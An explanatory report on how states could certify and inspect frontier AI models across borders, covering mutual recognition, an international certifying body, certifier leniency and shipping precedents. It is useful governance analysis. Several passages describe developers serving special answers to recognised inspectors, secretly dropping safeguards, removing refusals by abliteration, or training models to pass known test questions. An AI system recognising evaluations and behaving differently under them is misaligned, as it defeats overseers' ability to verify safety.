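# Verifying deployed frontier AI models across national jurisdictions

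## What it means to certify a model in one country and inspect it in another

Verifying a frontier AI model across borders means establishing, in one country, that a model from another country meets safety requirements. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies in a few countries build them, and people in nearly every country use them, mostly over the internet. The state where a company is based is well placed to examine a model before release. The states where people use the model carry much of the risk and must decide whether to trust that examination or conduct their own.

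For example, a company in country A might have its engineers and the master copy of its model there. A safety authority in A tests the model against a list of requirements, including that it give no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and issues a certificate. The company then copies the model to a data centre it rents in country C, where electricity is cheap, and sells access over the internet to people in country B. B's health ministry wants its hospitals to use the model, and an official there has to find out whether it is safe. She has A's certificate and an account with the service, but she has no authority over anyone in A or C.

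Country A is the home state: its law governs the developer, and the developer's staff and model are mainly there. Country B is a host state, where people use the model but whose law does not govern the developer's main establishment. (Engineers also say that a data centre "hosts" a model. A host state is a matter of users, not machines, so C counts as one only if people there use the model too.)

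In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Nine more countries soon joined them, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, but the United States and China did not. The signatories wanted evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks, and countries in every region to have access to evaluation they could trust. Seven weeks later nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. It commits them to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which covers both states that set their own standards and states that accept someone else's.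 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the United States, where they are based, did not.

Certification is a formal statement by an authority, or by a body it has approved, that a model or its developer meets stated requirements. The work behind it can vary greatly. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a demanding version for the United States, based on how the country's aviation regulator approves types of aircraft. The regulator first authorises the training. While training runs, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to demonstrate each one. If the developer shows after training that the model meets the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

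Actual practice is much less developed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Very few were binding, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, applied to the model's developer. Self-assessment was the most common form of evaluation. Country A, whose authority runs its own tests, is therefore ahead of most of the jurisdictions surveyed.

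Inspection is a check that an authority makes itself, or through experts it appoints, on whether a model or developer meets the requirements. Country A inspects when it tests the model before certifying it, and B inspects when its own experts put questions to the service. Both need a requirement to check against. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification in this sense from assessment, the more open-ended work of finding out what a system can do and what effects it might have. B's official could check the model against A's list of requirements or B's own law, and a model might pass one and fail the other.

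Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's certificates or inspection reports instead of repeating the work. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* sets the general terms for goods. Members must accept one another's assessment results "whenever possible", even where the procedures differ, provided the importing state is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The importing state may first want to discuss the competence of the exporting state's testing bodies, and may accept results only from bodies that the exporting state has designated. It can still make "reasonable spot checks" on its own territory. For example, it could accept a foreign certificate for a kettle and also check one taken from a shop.

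Mutual recognition of AI certificates is at an early stage. The United Kingdom and Canada have agreed to develop interoperable security standards "to enable recognition" of good practices, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, but that agreement does not go as far as accepting each other's certificates. A different proposal would certify country A's whole oversight system rather than each firm or model.

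### What the certificate has to cover

When the official in B types a question into the service, the answer depends on more than the model. The model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and together with its code they determine its behaviour. The company adds system instructions (text that the model receives before a conversation starts, usually hidden from the user), filters that screen inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and the serving software that runs everything on the data centre's chips. The model and these additions make up the deployed configuration. Reuel and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a system that consists of several models and components, including input and output filters, and that keeps changing while people use it.

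Suppose the authority in country A tested the model with a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The company later switches the filter off in country C because it was also blocking medical students. A certificate that identifies the model by its weights would still match, because the weights have not changed, but the protection the authority measured would be gone. Conversely, an authority that tests the weights without the filters might reject a model that is safe enough with them.

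Different users may also get different configurations. The developer could give users in B different system instructions from users in A. A firm in B could also build a product on the model and add its own instructions and filters, which the developer may never see. In that second case, the firm's part of the configuration is within B's jurisdiction, the developer's part is abroad, and neither company can describe the whole to an inspector.

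Reuel and colleagues point out that developers continually change large commercial models and often replace a version without notice. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, when a product changes after approval, the new assessment should go only as far as necessary to establish whether the product still conforms. To apply that rule to a model, somebody has to decide which changes matter. A new set of weights presumably does, while a reworded sentence in the system instructions might or might not. Reuel and colleagues list among their open problems how small an update must be to be left out of a register of models, what such a register should record, and how anyone would verify the entries.

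### Three ways for a model to reach a host state

In the case of A, B and C, the model is closed, meaning that its weights stay with the developer and other people use it over the network. The users, their devices, the cables and perhaps a sales office are in B. Physically, the official can only send inputs and read outputs, which specialists call black-box access. She may have further legal powers. For example, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

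Black-box checks of a public service have at least three limits, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND on how states could check compliance with AI rules. First, they miss any use of the model that isn't public. Second, a dishonest provider might recognise an inspector by her questions or internet address and give her specially prepared answers, though the paper adds that recognising a test may be difficult. Third, outputs reveal little about a model's history. If the model helps with something dangerous, the inspector cannot tell whether someone trained the safeguards away or they never worked.

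If the data centre were in B instead of C, a copy of the weights would be on B's territory. B's inspectors could enter the building, count the machines, measure the power supply and interview the technicians, but they might still learn little about the model. Baker and colleagues warn that finding a data centre falls far short of knowing what its machines are doing. The developer can keep the weights encrypted, and the engineers who understand the system may all be in A. Some of B's users may also be getting their answers from a data centre in another country. In the original case, where the data centre is in C, B would have to ask C to inspect it, and C may have no users and no particular reason to look.

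A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. B's inspectors can then put a complete copy on their own machines and have white-box access, meaning they can examine the weights and run computations on the model's internal workings. But they can't see the rest of the configuration, because everyone who downloads the model supplies their own instructions, filters and software, if any, and can also alter the weights. In the declaration that Government.nl published, developers acknowledged the risk from removing safeguards, "including abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. They also promised to have ways of shutting models down, but only for operations within their control, which excludes a copy on a stranger's computer in B.

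### What the host has to check

If B relies on A's certificate, it relies on three claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The first is that A issued the certificate soundly. The requirements must be right, the tests must measure them, and the testers must be competent and independent of the company. This is hard even with goodwill on all sides. *Certified Safe* says the main obstacles to its own scheme include writing requirements specific and complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready for deployment, and devising reliable experiments for each. Baker and colleagues caution that one can verify beyond doubt that a model scores below some limit on some test and still not know whether the limit makes anyone safer. This caution applies to every kind of inspection.

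B also has to know that the company is serving the model A certified, and that the rest of the deployed configuration is unchanged. The company might have swapped in a cheaper model, dropped a filter, or released an update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building verification into the hardware that runs AI, says it is worth verifying that the model in service has passed an evaluation against the relevant rules and that particular safeguards are in place. Reuel and colleagues treat verifying that the deployed version matches the audited one as an open research question.

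The remaining claim is that the model still behaves as A certified. This claim and the claim about identity can each be true when the other is false. An identical configuration can behave differently when users in B write in a language that A's testers never tried, or when somebody finds a new way of wording a forbidden request. Conversely, a company can replace the model with a new version that behaves just as well, leaving B with an uncertified model but no additional danger.

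A host that checks two of these claims thoroughly and neglects the third has gained less than it might think. Baker and colleagues make the point about their own breakdown of the verification problem, and the logic carries over. Let the chance of catching a violation be $p_1$ for an unsound certificate, $p_2$ for a substituted model and $p_3$ for changed behaviour. A developer who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so the host's real chance of catching the cheat is

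$$p = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3).$$

With made-up values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.2. It is a rule of thumb. As the paper notes, it does not cover a developer who commits small violations in several places at once. It also does not cover honest mistakes, which happen regardless of which check is weakest.

B's task is also harder because the evidence it needs is in other countries. The test reports behind the certificate are in A, and the machines B would have to inspect to confirm which model is running are in C, so B can examine only the model's answers.

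### Five conditions that make inspecting a physical good informative

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the terms used in certification, traces them to a short list that its drafters first compiled for certifying "traditional manufactured goods". Cars are a familiar example. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, contrasts AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The public learns something useful from such a crash test because five conditions hold, or nearly hold. Experiments must determine whether they hold for AI models.

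1. The inspector holds the item. The agency has the car on its own premises and can fit instruments to it, take it apart and destroy it, without asking the manufacturer to open a door.

2. The item is the one on sale. If inspectors take a car from a dealer's stock, their findings apply to the cars that customers drive. If the manufacturer picks the car or prepares it specially, the findings apply to that car.

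3. The item stays as it was. Apart from wear, a car that passed in spring is the same car in autumn. When the factory changes the design, the change produces a different article, which inspectors can get hold of and compare with the old one.

4. The item behaves under test as it does in use. Steel folds in a laboratory as it folds on a road, so long as the test reproduces the speed and angle of a real collision. The inspector has to worry about whether the test is realistic, but not about whether the car responds to being tested.

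5. The test can be repeated. A second laboratory, in another country, can crash another car of the same type and expect nearly the same measurements. A host state that doubts the home state's report can run the test again and compare the numbers.

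## Theory: how states could divide the work, and what certifiers gain by leniency

A state can't buy a copy of a closed model to test, as it could buy a car, so to repeat the home state's tests it needs the developer's consent, a law that compels access, or an agreement with the home state. Four designs differ in who tests the model, who sees the developer's secrets, and who can keep the model off the market.

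### Four designs

Under home certification with recognition abroad, the authority in country A, or a private body that it approves, tests the model and sees the confidential material. Country B accepts the certificate and so gives up most of its power to exclude the model, though it may keep a right to spot checks. In other industries, national accreditation bodies, which vouch for the competence of laboratories and certifiers, already recognise each other's work through two worldwide networks, IAF and ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI governance, counts membership of these networks as one indicator of a country's capacity for cross-border work on AI. Membership is weak evidence about frontier models, since a country's laboratories can be excellent at testing household appliances but employ nobody who can test a model for biological risks.

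Under host inspection, B makes its own check a condition of market access. It doesn't have to trust A, and it can decide on each model separately. But the developer faces a separate inspection in every market, and secrets can leak from each host that gets more than black-box access. Some certification systems forbid such repeat testing. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs schemes for electrical equipment, does not let its members duplicate each other's tests, because a state could use a second test to make approval more onerous or political, according to Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

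Direct inspection by an international body follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would set standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. International inspectors would see the secrets, and states would act on the inspectors' reports. The main attraction is credibility. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to the regular inspection of a lift, because people might have less faith in a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected it.

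Nuclear inspections are a limited precedent for AI. As Trager and colleagues point out, inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. An AI agency would have to inspect the most advanced states, because the frontier developers are there. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the response is political and often slow. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted more intrusive inspections than any before because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments would presumably have to be about as worried about AI to accept an agency with similar powers.

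The remaining design, jurisdictional certification, has an international body examine A's oversight system and leaves A's regulator to examine the developer.

| Design | Who tests the model | Who sees the secrets | Who can exclude a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home certification, recognised abroad | Home authority or a body it approves | The same | Home authority; hosts only through exceptions to the agreement |
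| Host inspection for market access | Each host | Each host that gets deep access | Each host, in its own market |
| International inspection | Staff of the international body | The same | States, after the body reports a violation |
| Jurisdictional certification | Home regulator, or the international body if the home state asks it to | Mainly the home regulator | Other states, by refusing AI from an uncertified state |

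### The proposed International AI Organization

The fullest account of jurisdictional certification comes from Trager and eleven co-authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, a company such a regime could cover. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO). Its models are the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering. The IAIO would work with national regulators on minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. It would then certify each state that had written the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The assessment would probably cover results as well as laws, since the Financial Action Task Force scores countries on eleven outcomes.

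One possible set of standards would require a certified state to license three activities. Developers would need a licence to build and deploy any model that took more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Firms that train large models would also need a licence, and would have to show that their systems were secure. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence as well. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. The data centre licence would matter to the official in B because C would have to supervise the data centre that serves her or risk losing its own certificate.

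Because the IAIO could not punish anyone, enforcement would rely on other states' import laws, which would ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. If A lost its certificate, B would have to stop its hospitals from using A's model and also turn away a scanner from certified country D if the scanner's software contained that model. Certified states could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export controls would have to develop further. A service delivered over the internet does not pass through a port, where customs officers could hold it as they would a scanner.

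International agreements often fail at enforcement because punishing a violator is a burden that every state would rather leave to another. The proposal tries to reverse this by requiring states to put the trade restrictions into their own law to be certified. If state B kept buying from an uncertified state A, B could lose its certificate as well, so states would need to organise collectively to avoid enforcing the ban. Trager and colleagues support the use of trade measures with a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

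This rule has drawbacks, which the proposal acknowledges. It takes more political will to launch than a voluntary ban, and if a major market left, others might follow, leaving only the voluntary version or nothing at all. The penalty also affects models that were tested properly. If most leading developers are in A, withdrawing A's certificate removes all their models from B's hospitals, including those that A's regulator tested well. Other states would hesitate to do that, and A would know it. To keep powerful states involved, the proposal suggests reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those states have the most to gain from a lenient assessment, and they would help run the body that assesses them.

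The plan also assumes that the leading AI states already regulate their developers. Other states have been slow to do so, and an IAIO set up now would have little to certify in most of the twenty middle-power jurisdictions.

### Why domestic regulators would examine the firms

The IAIO would leave oversight of developers to domestic regulators mainly to protect secrets. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the developer built it, including the algorithms and data preparation methods. Trager and colleagues expect that this knowledge would probably spread if international staff had such access to the most advanced firms. Historians of the IAEA believe that some states used that agency to acquire nuclear technology. Domestic regulators would act as a "firewall" because they would see the secrets, while the IAIO would see only how the regulators worked. Domestic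 regulators could also respond to a violation faster than an international body.

Many states could not afford such a regulator. The IAIO would therefore monitor a state's firms directly if the state asked, and the state would impose any penalties. A small state could avoid the cost of building an agency and might be certified sooner. Some states might ask for this even if they could manage alone, since other states would trust outside monitoring more.

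Updating the standards could still leak information through the firewall. Suppose a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The licensing threshold would then be ten times too high, but the IAIO could not correct it without learning of the discovery, and disclosing it to the IAIO might reveal it to the developer's rivals. A regulator could report how much computation a model took and how well it scored, without describing the method. A state could also recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources, although other states would find an unexplained recommendation less persuasive. Neither solution is complete, and the authors expect states to withhold some information that other states would need.

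An IAIO certificate mostly gives B evidence that A's certificates are sound. It would be evidence about the deployed model only if the standards required regulators in A and C to keep checking after certification, and the regulators did so.

### Whether trade law would allow the ban

A state that lost its certificate could challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization, but Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the ban would probably survive. The main agreements on goods and services let states restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Separate exceptions cover essential security interests. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also allows technical requirements for safety, preferably based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

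However, the exceptions usually concern the product, while this ban would concern the government that oversees how the product is made. A model from an uncertified state might still be safe. The authors reply that the exceptions "arguably" extend to how a product is made.

The ban might also have to pass a necessity test, which weighs the importance of the interest it protects, how much it contributes to that interest, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Public safety is important, and the authors think it would justify a good deal of restriction. They think the other factors depend on how states design the ban, and that it would probably pass if it worked. The most likely difficulty is that a developer in an uncertified state could offer to let B inspect its model as a less restrictive alternative. B would then have to explain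 why inspecting one model was not enough, which is easier the less a host can learn from inspection. The authors add that trade panels have not always interpreted the test consistently and that lawyers still debate whether these agreements cover AI at all.

### What a home certifier gains by leniency

All four designs depend on someone in A examining the model well, unless B or an international body repeats the whole examination. A's regulator can demand documents and question engineers under its own law. It also has reason to be careful, because the staff and the weights are on its territory and an accident or theft there would probably hurt A first.

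But A also collects the taxes and the jobs, and perhaps the prestige of a national champion, while much of the harm from a bad model may fall abroad. If a tenth of the expected harm falls in A, a regulator that counts only domestic losses underestimates the danger tenfold. Banking regulators face the same problem. In *Supervising cross-border banks*, Beck, Todorov and Wagner find that foreign deposits, foreign assets and foreign shareholders each distort the decisions of a bank's home regulator, although the distortions can cancel out when the three are balanced. Data on individual banks from the financial crisis supported their theory. A developer with most of its users abroad and most of its owners at home would be an unbalanced case.

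The distortion should vary with the type of harm. An engineered pandemic would reach A too, so A has good reason to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Bad medical advice in a language that only people in B speak would do A almost no harm, so A's regulator may never test for it.

American bank supervision shows how much local interests can affect the way identical rules are applied. Some banks have a federal and a state supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law, so neither can choose the easier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, compared the ratings the two gave the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded them about twice as often. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors. The working paper attributed some of the leniency to industry influence over the regulators. The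 published version instead linked it to the weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their resources. It found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient toward future employers. A regulator in A could therefore be too lenient because it cares about A's economy, even if it is honest and its staff have no hope of jobs at the developer.

State regulators objected to the study. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* quoted a critic who considered it biased because two of its four original authors worked in the Federal Reserve system. But the ratings are confidential, so the research required an insider. The objection is stronger against the assumption that the federal ratings are correct, since a supervisor can also be too harsh. The higher failure rates in lenient states suggest that at least some of the leniency was a mistake.

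### Shopping for a certifier when there are few developers

A's authority might approve private certifiers and let the developer choose and pay one. Economists have mostly studied this arrangement in markets with many sellers, especially in credit ratings, where a bond's issuer pays an agency to rate it.

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) treats a seller's choice of certifier as a game. The seller picks a certifier, the certifier examines the product and decides whether to endorse it, and users decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users. A seller with a mediocre product needs a tough certifier to convince anyone, while a seller with an attractive product can choose a more lenient one and concede less to users. If that holds for AI,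 the models that hospitals most want would tend to have the least demanding certificates.

Sellers can also try more than one certifier. *Fear of Rejection* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) describes conditions under which a seller applies first to a demanding certifier that does not reveal its rejections and then, if rejected, to an easier one. A buyer who sees only the easier certifier's certificate doesn't know about the first attempt.

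In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model competition between certifiers and find that, under a broad range of assumptions, a market works less well with two rating agencies than with one. In their model an investment is good or bad with equal probability, and a rating agency gets an imperfect signal of which. The agency shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take them at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also lets the issuer buy only the higher rating. Agencies also inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting.

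A host that recognises certificates without checking them is like a trusting investor. A mutual recognition agreement can oblige even a sceptical host to accept certificates unchecked. Bolton and colleagues note a similar effect in finance, where rules that allow fund managers to buy only highly rated investments give them less reason to check the ratings themselves.

Frontier AI has few developers, and they are closely watched, but economic models suggest that having few clients gives a certifier more reason to be lenient. Bolton and colleagues find that a rating agency inflates ratings more for issuers that bring it large or repeated business. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel 2015) reaches a stronger result for markets with few issuers. A rating agency in such a market wants a reputation for credibility among investors and a private reputation for leniency among issuers,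 and it may accept some damage to its credibility to appear lenient to issuers. The theory fits the market for securities built from risky American mortgages, where ratings went badly wrong. In one sample of these securities, twelve firms arranged 80% of the business. A private certifier for frontier AI would probably have fewer than twelve clients, and could hardly afford to lose one.

An AI certifier's reputation would also protect the public less than a credit rating agency's. A bad bond rating comes to light when the bond defaults, but catastrophic failures of AI models may be rare and hard to trace to a certificate, so a lenient certifier could keep its good reputation for years.

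The theory applies less well to a government authority that takes no fees from developers. It loses no income when it rejects a model, and a developer cannot change home state as easily as an issuer changes rating agency. Recognition agreements could make shopping possible again, because if B accepted certificates from A, D and E equally, a developer with offices in all three could apply wherever the tests were easiest. States could prevent this by allowing only the state where a developer mainly keeps its staff and weights to certify its models. Even then, governments might compete for developers by relaxing their rules, so states would want assurance that others were not undercutting them, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes. Careful developers have a similar concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent auditors with deep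 access to developers, warns that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the rest.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that issuers should pay before they know the rating, that agencies should disclose every rating an issuer requests, and that regulators should oversee the agencies' methods. For AI, a developer could pay a fixed fee in advance, and the certifier could report failed applications to every host. Advance payment removes the certifier's reward for giving a good result. Researchers in India have tried a similar change with environmental auditors. Advance payment may also give the certifier less reason to invest in accurate tests, so regulators would still need to oversee its methods.

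### What a host inspector wants

B's inspectors have no stake in A's national champion, but B may have a champion of its own. It could demand tests that are expensive for A's developer but that B's developer already passes. Trade agreements rely on international standards partly because governments are tempted to favour domestic products. B might also want the technology of A's developer, and an inspection with access to the weights and training methods would give B an easy way to get it. A developer that refuses deep access may be protecting legitimate secrets or hiding a defect, and B cannot easily tell which.

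A host is sometimes lenient. B's health ministry wants the model in its hospitals, and an inspector who rejects it will have to explain why patients should wait. B may also lack the staff to inspect the model at all. Trager and colleagues consider a capable domestic agency infeasible for many smaller or less developed states.

Pooling the work internationally solves some of these problems, but how well depends on the countries. In *Supranational Supervision*, Beck and Wagner (2014) argue that joint bank supervision is most worthwhile when a failure in one country does much harm in others and when the countries are similar. Frontier AI meets the first condition better than the second, since states that are home to leading developers want different things from a supervisor than states that only buy their products. This favours starting with a small group of similar states. Trager and colleagues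 discuss such clubs, whose members could share secrets more freely and agree sooner but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the IAIO proposal, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that the IAIO could begin with a few major players and use trade to draw in others.

Risky business can move to countries outside a club. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner studied large loans by international banks and found that when supervisors in some countries cooperated more closely, banks tended to book loans through subsidiaries in other countries, especially riskier loans. AI developers might likewise run their least defensible services in data centres outside the club, unless its import ban applied to a model wherever it ran.

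### How much inspection deters cheating

Inspection can prevent violations as well as find them. A developer that thinks only of money will cheat if the gain is greater than the expected loss. If $G$ is the gain from cheating, $i$ the chance of an inspection, $d$ the chance that an inspection detects the cheating, and $L$ the loss if it does, then cheating does not pay when

$$i \times d \times L > G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i > \frac{G}{d \times L}.$$

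As an illustration, suppose a developer could gain $200 million by secretly dropping a safeguard that slows its model down, but would lose $2 billion in fines and sales if caught. If an inspection detects the change half the time, the chance of an inspection must exceed 20% for the developer to lose money on average by dropping the safeguard.

| Gain | Loss if caught | Detection rate | Inspection rate must exceed |
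|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $2bn | 50% | 20% |
| $200m | $2bn | 20% | 50% |
| $200m | $1bn | 50% | 40% |
| $200m | $150m | 50% | No rate is enough |

The 20% detection rate comes from the weakest check in the earlier example. The last row shows the position of a small host. If the most B can do is close a market worth $150 million, it cannot deter cheating worth $200 million, even with constant, perfect inspections. It needs other states to act on its findings, which is the strongest argument for a shared import ban. The threat must also be credible. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that governments will carry it out, the required inspection rate doubles.

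With only a few developers, a well-funded host could inspect them all. At an inspection rate of 100%, a detection rate just above 10% would be enough in the original example. The outcome would then depend on whether inspectors can recognise cheating.

The detection rate may also fall as inspections increase. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2013) model a bond issuer that can manipulate the information a rating agency receives. Passing a stricter screening is worth more to the issuer, so stricter screening can lead to more manipulation, and the agency may do best to give up screening even when more of it would cost nothing. Suppose B doubles its inspection rate from 20% to 40%, and the developer responds by preparing special answers for inspectors, which cuts the detection rate from 50% to 25%. The chance of catching a cheat stays at 10%, although B pays for twice as many inspections.

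### What a second check catches

Deterrence does nothing about a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe. There the value of a host inspection lies in catching what the home certifier missed. Take 1,000 models, again with illustrative figures, of which 100 fail the standard. The home certifier wrongly passes 40% of those, so 40 unsafe models, or 4% of all models, reach the market with certificates. The host inspects a quarter of the certified models, which on average includes 10 of the 40, and detects 60% of those. It catches 6 and leaves 34, or 3.4% of all models:

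$$0.10 \times 0.40 \times (1 - 0.25 \times 0.60) = 0.034.$$

The home certifier could have achieved the same result by passing 34% of failing models instead of 40%. If the host inspected every certified model, only 1.6% would go undetected.

A second check can also make the first one worse. If the home certifier is less careful because it expects the host to catch its mistakes, it might pass 50 of every 100 failing models. If the host then catches 15% of those 50, 42 or 43 remain on its market, which is more than if the host had never inspected.

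The calculation assumes that the host detects 60% of the unsafe models it inspects, but these are the difficult cases, which the home certifier has already missed. If both states use the same tests, the host will also miss any model that the home certifier missed because of a blind spot in the tests. Suppose the blind spot accounts for 20 of the 40 unsafe models, and the home certifier missed the other 20 through carelessness or leniency. The host can catch only models in the second group. At the original inspection rate, it catches 3 models instead of 6, and the unsafe share is 3.7%. If it inspects every model, the share is 2.8% instead of 1.6%. If the blind spot accounts for all 40, the host catches none of them at any inspection rate, and the share stays at 4%.

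Common standards make this more likely. Mutual recognition is easier when states use the same tests, and an IAIO would push national regulators to adopt them. Shared tests help B trust A's certificate, but they also make B's own inspection less likely to find what A missed. Repeating A's tests is still somewhat useful, because a different result may reveal a lenient certifier or a model that someone has changed since certification. To find faults that A's tests cannot detect, B needs different tests, and it could start with questions in its own languages about its own hospitals.

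## Records from other industries: ships, aircraft, cars and medicines

Shipping has real inspection rates, unlike the illustrative ones in the last calculations. European port authorities have coordinated their inspections of foreign ships since 1982, and they publish the results every year. Aviation and the car industry each provide a well-documented example of home certification failing. The record for medicines shows how long two regulators took to trust each other's inspectors. A randomised trial in India tested a way to make private auditors honest.

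### Ships

A shipowner registers each ship in a country, and the ship flies that country's flag. The flag state must make sure the ship meets the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, so it has the role of the home state. But the owner can choose a flag state where the company has no staff and the ship never calls. Many flag states also leave surveys to classification societies, private bodies that check ships and issue certificates on the state's behalf, usually for a fee from the owner. The owner therefore picks both the certifier and the government behind it, the arrangement that the economic theory of certification gives most reason to distrust.

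The state whose port the ship enters acts as the host. Its inspections, known as port state control, are a "second line of defence" behind the flag state, according to IMO's *Port State Control*. The inspector starts with the ship's certificates and other documents, and if they are valid, the inspection should normally end there. To go further, she needs "clear grounds" to believe that the ship does not substantially match its certificates, or that the crew don't know essential procedures. If she then finds a serious defect, the port state can detain the ship until the owner repairs it, or let it sail only as far as a suitable repair yard.

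This rule protects owners from arbitrary delay, but an inspector can still find plenty of evidence because she is on the ship. DNV's *Port State Control* (2026), a review by a classification society, gives examples of serious defects from early 2026, including a smoke detector repaired with rubber tape and an emergency generator that failed to take over in a simulated blackout. Anyone on board could notice the tape, and one test revealed the generator's failure. The official in country B might also find clear grounds for suspicion in a model's answers, but she would have no equivalent of an engine room to inspect and nothing to detain.

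Port states can't inspect every ship, so they choose which ones to inspect based on risk. Nine regional groups of port authorities coordinate the work, and the United States runs its own system. The Paris MoU, the group for Europe and the North Atlantic, gives each ship a risk profile based on factors including its age, type and inspection history. A ship can face an extra inspection if it is reported for erratic navigation or if its classification society suspends it.

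A ship's flag also matters. The Paris MoU sorts flag states into white, grey and black lists by comparing detentions with inspections over three years. The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with rates calculated from the report's counts.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
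| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Detention rates differ widely between flags. A flag that accepts almost any shipowner soon has more detentions, and its ships then face more inspections. But the threshold for the white list is lenient. Panama was on it even though its ships were detained more often than the regional average of about 4%, and it could have had 369 detentions before dropping to the grey list. The Paris MoU also rates classification societies, and for 2025 it put none in its lowest category, even though it found "a measurable decline" in the quality of some of them. It plans to change how it calculates both ratings in July 2027.

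In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections. They found defects in 60%, detained ships 688 times (4.18%) and banned 19 ships from their ports. The detention rate has risen for two years in a row and is well above its pre-pandemic level. The annual report found no particular kind of defect that explained the rise. In Asia and the Pacific, the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* recorded 35,546 inspections, the most in that group's history, and 1,255 detentions (3.53%). Its inspectors boarded about 66% of the ships that visited the region, far more than the 25% inspection rate in the earlier example of the host that checks certified models. Even at that rate, they found defects in about two thirds of inspections.

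A detention rate depends on the inspectors as well as the ships. The American rate was only 0.85% in 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). Perhaps bad ships avoid American ports, or perhaps the Coast Guard detains less readily or calculates the rate differently. In autumn 2025 the Paris and Tokyo MOUs ran a joint campaign on ballast water, and the Tokyo MOU's members recorded three times as many ballast-water defects that year as the year before, presumably at least partly because inspectors were looking for them more closely.

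Shipowners prepare for these campaigns. DNV offers operators a planning tool whose checklists combine a ship's earlier defects, what each port is known to focus on, and the questions in the current campaign. Such preparation is mostly welcome, because the easiest way to pass a fire pump inspection is to make sure the pump works. But an AI developer that knew an inspector's questions could train its model to answer them well without changing anything else.

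### Whether port inspections prevent accidents

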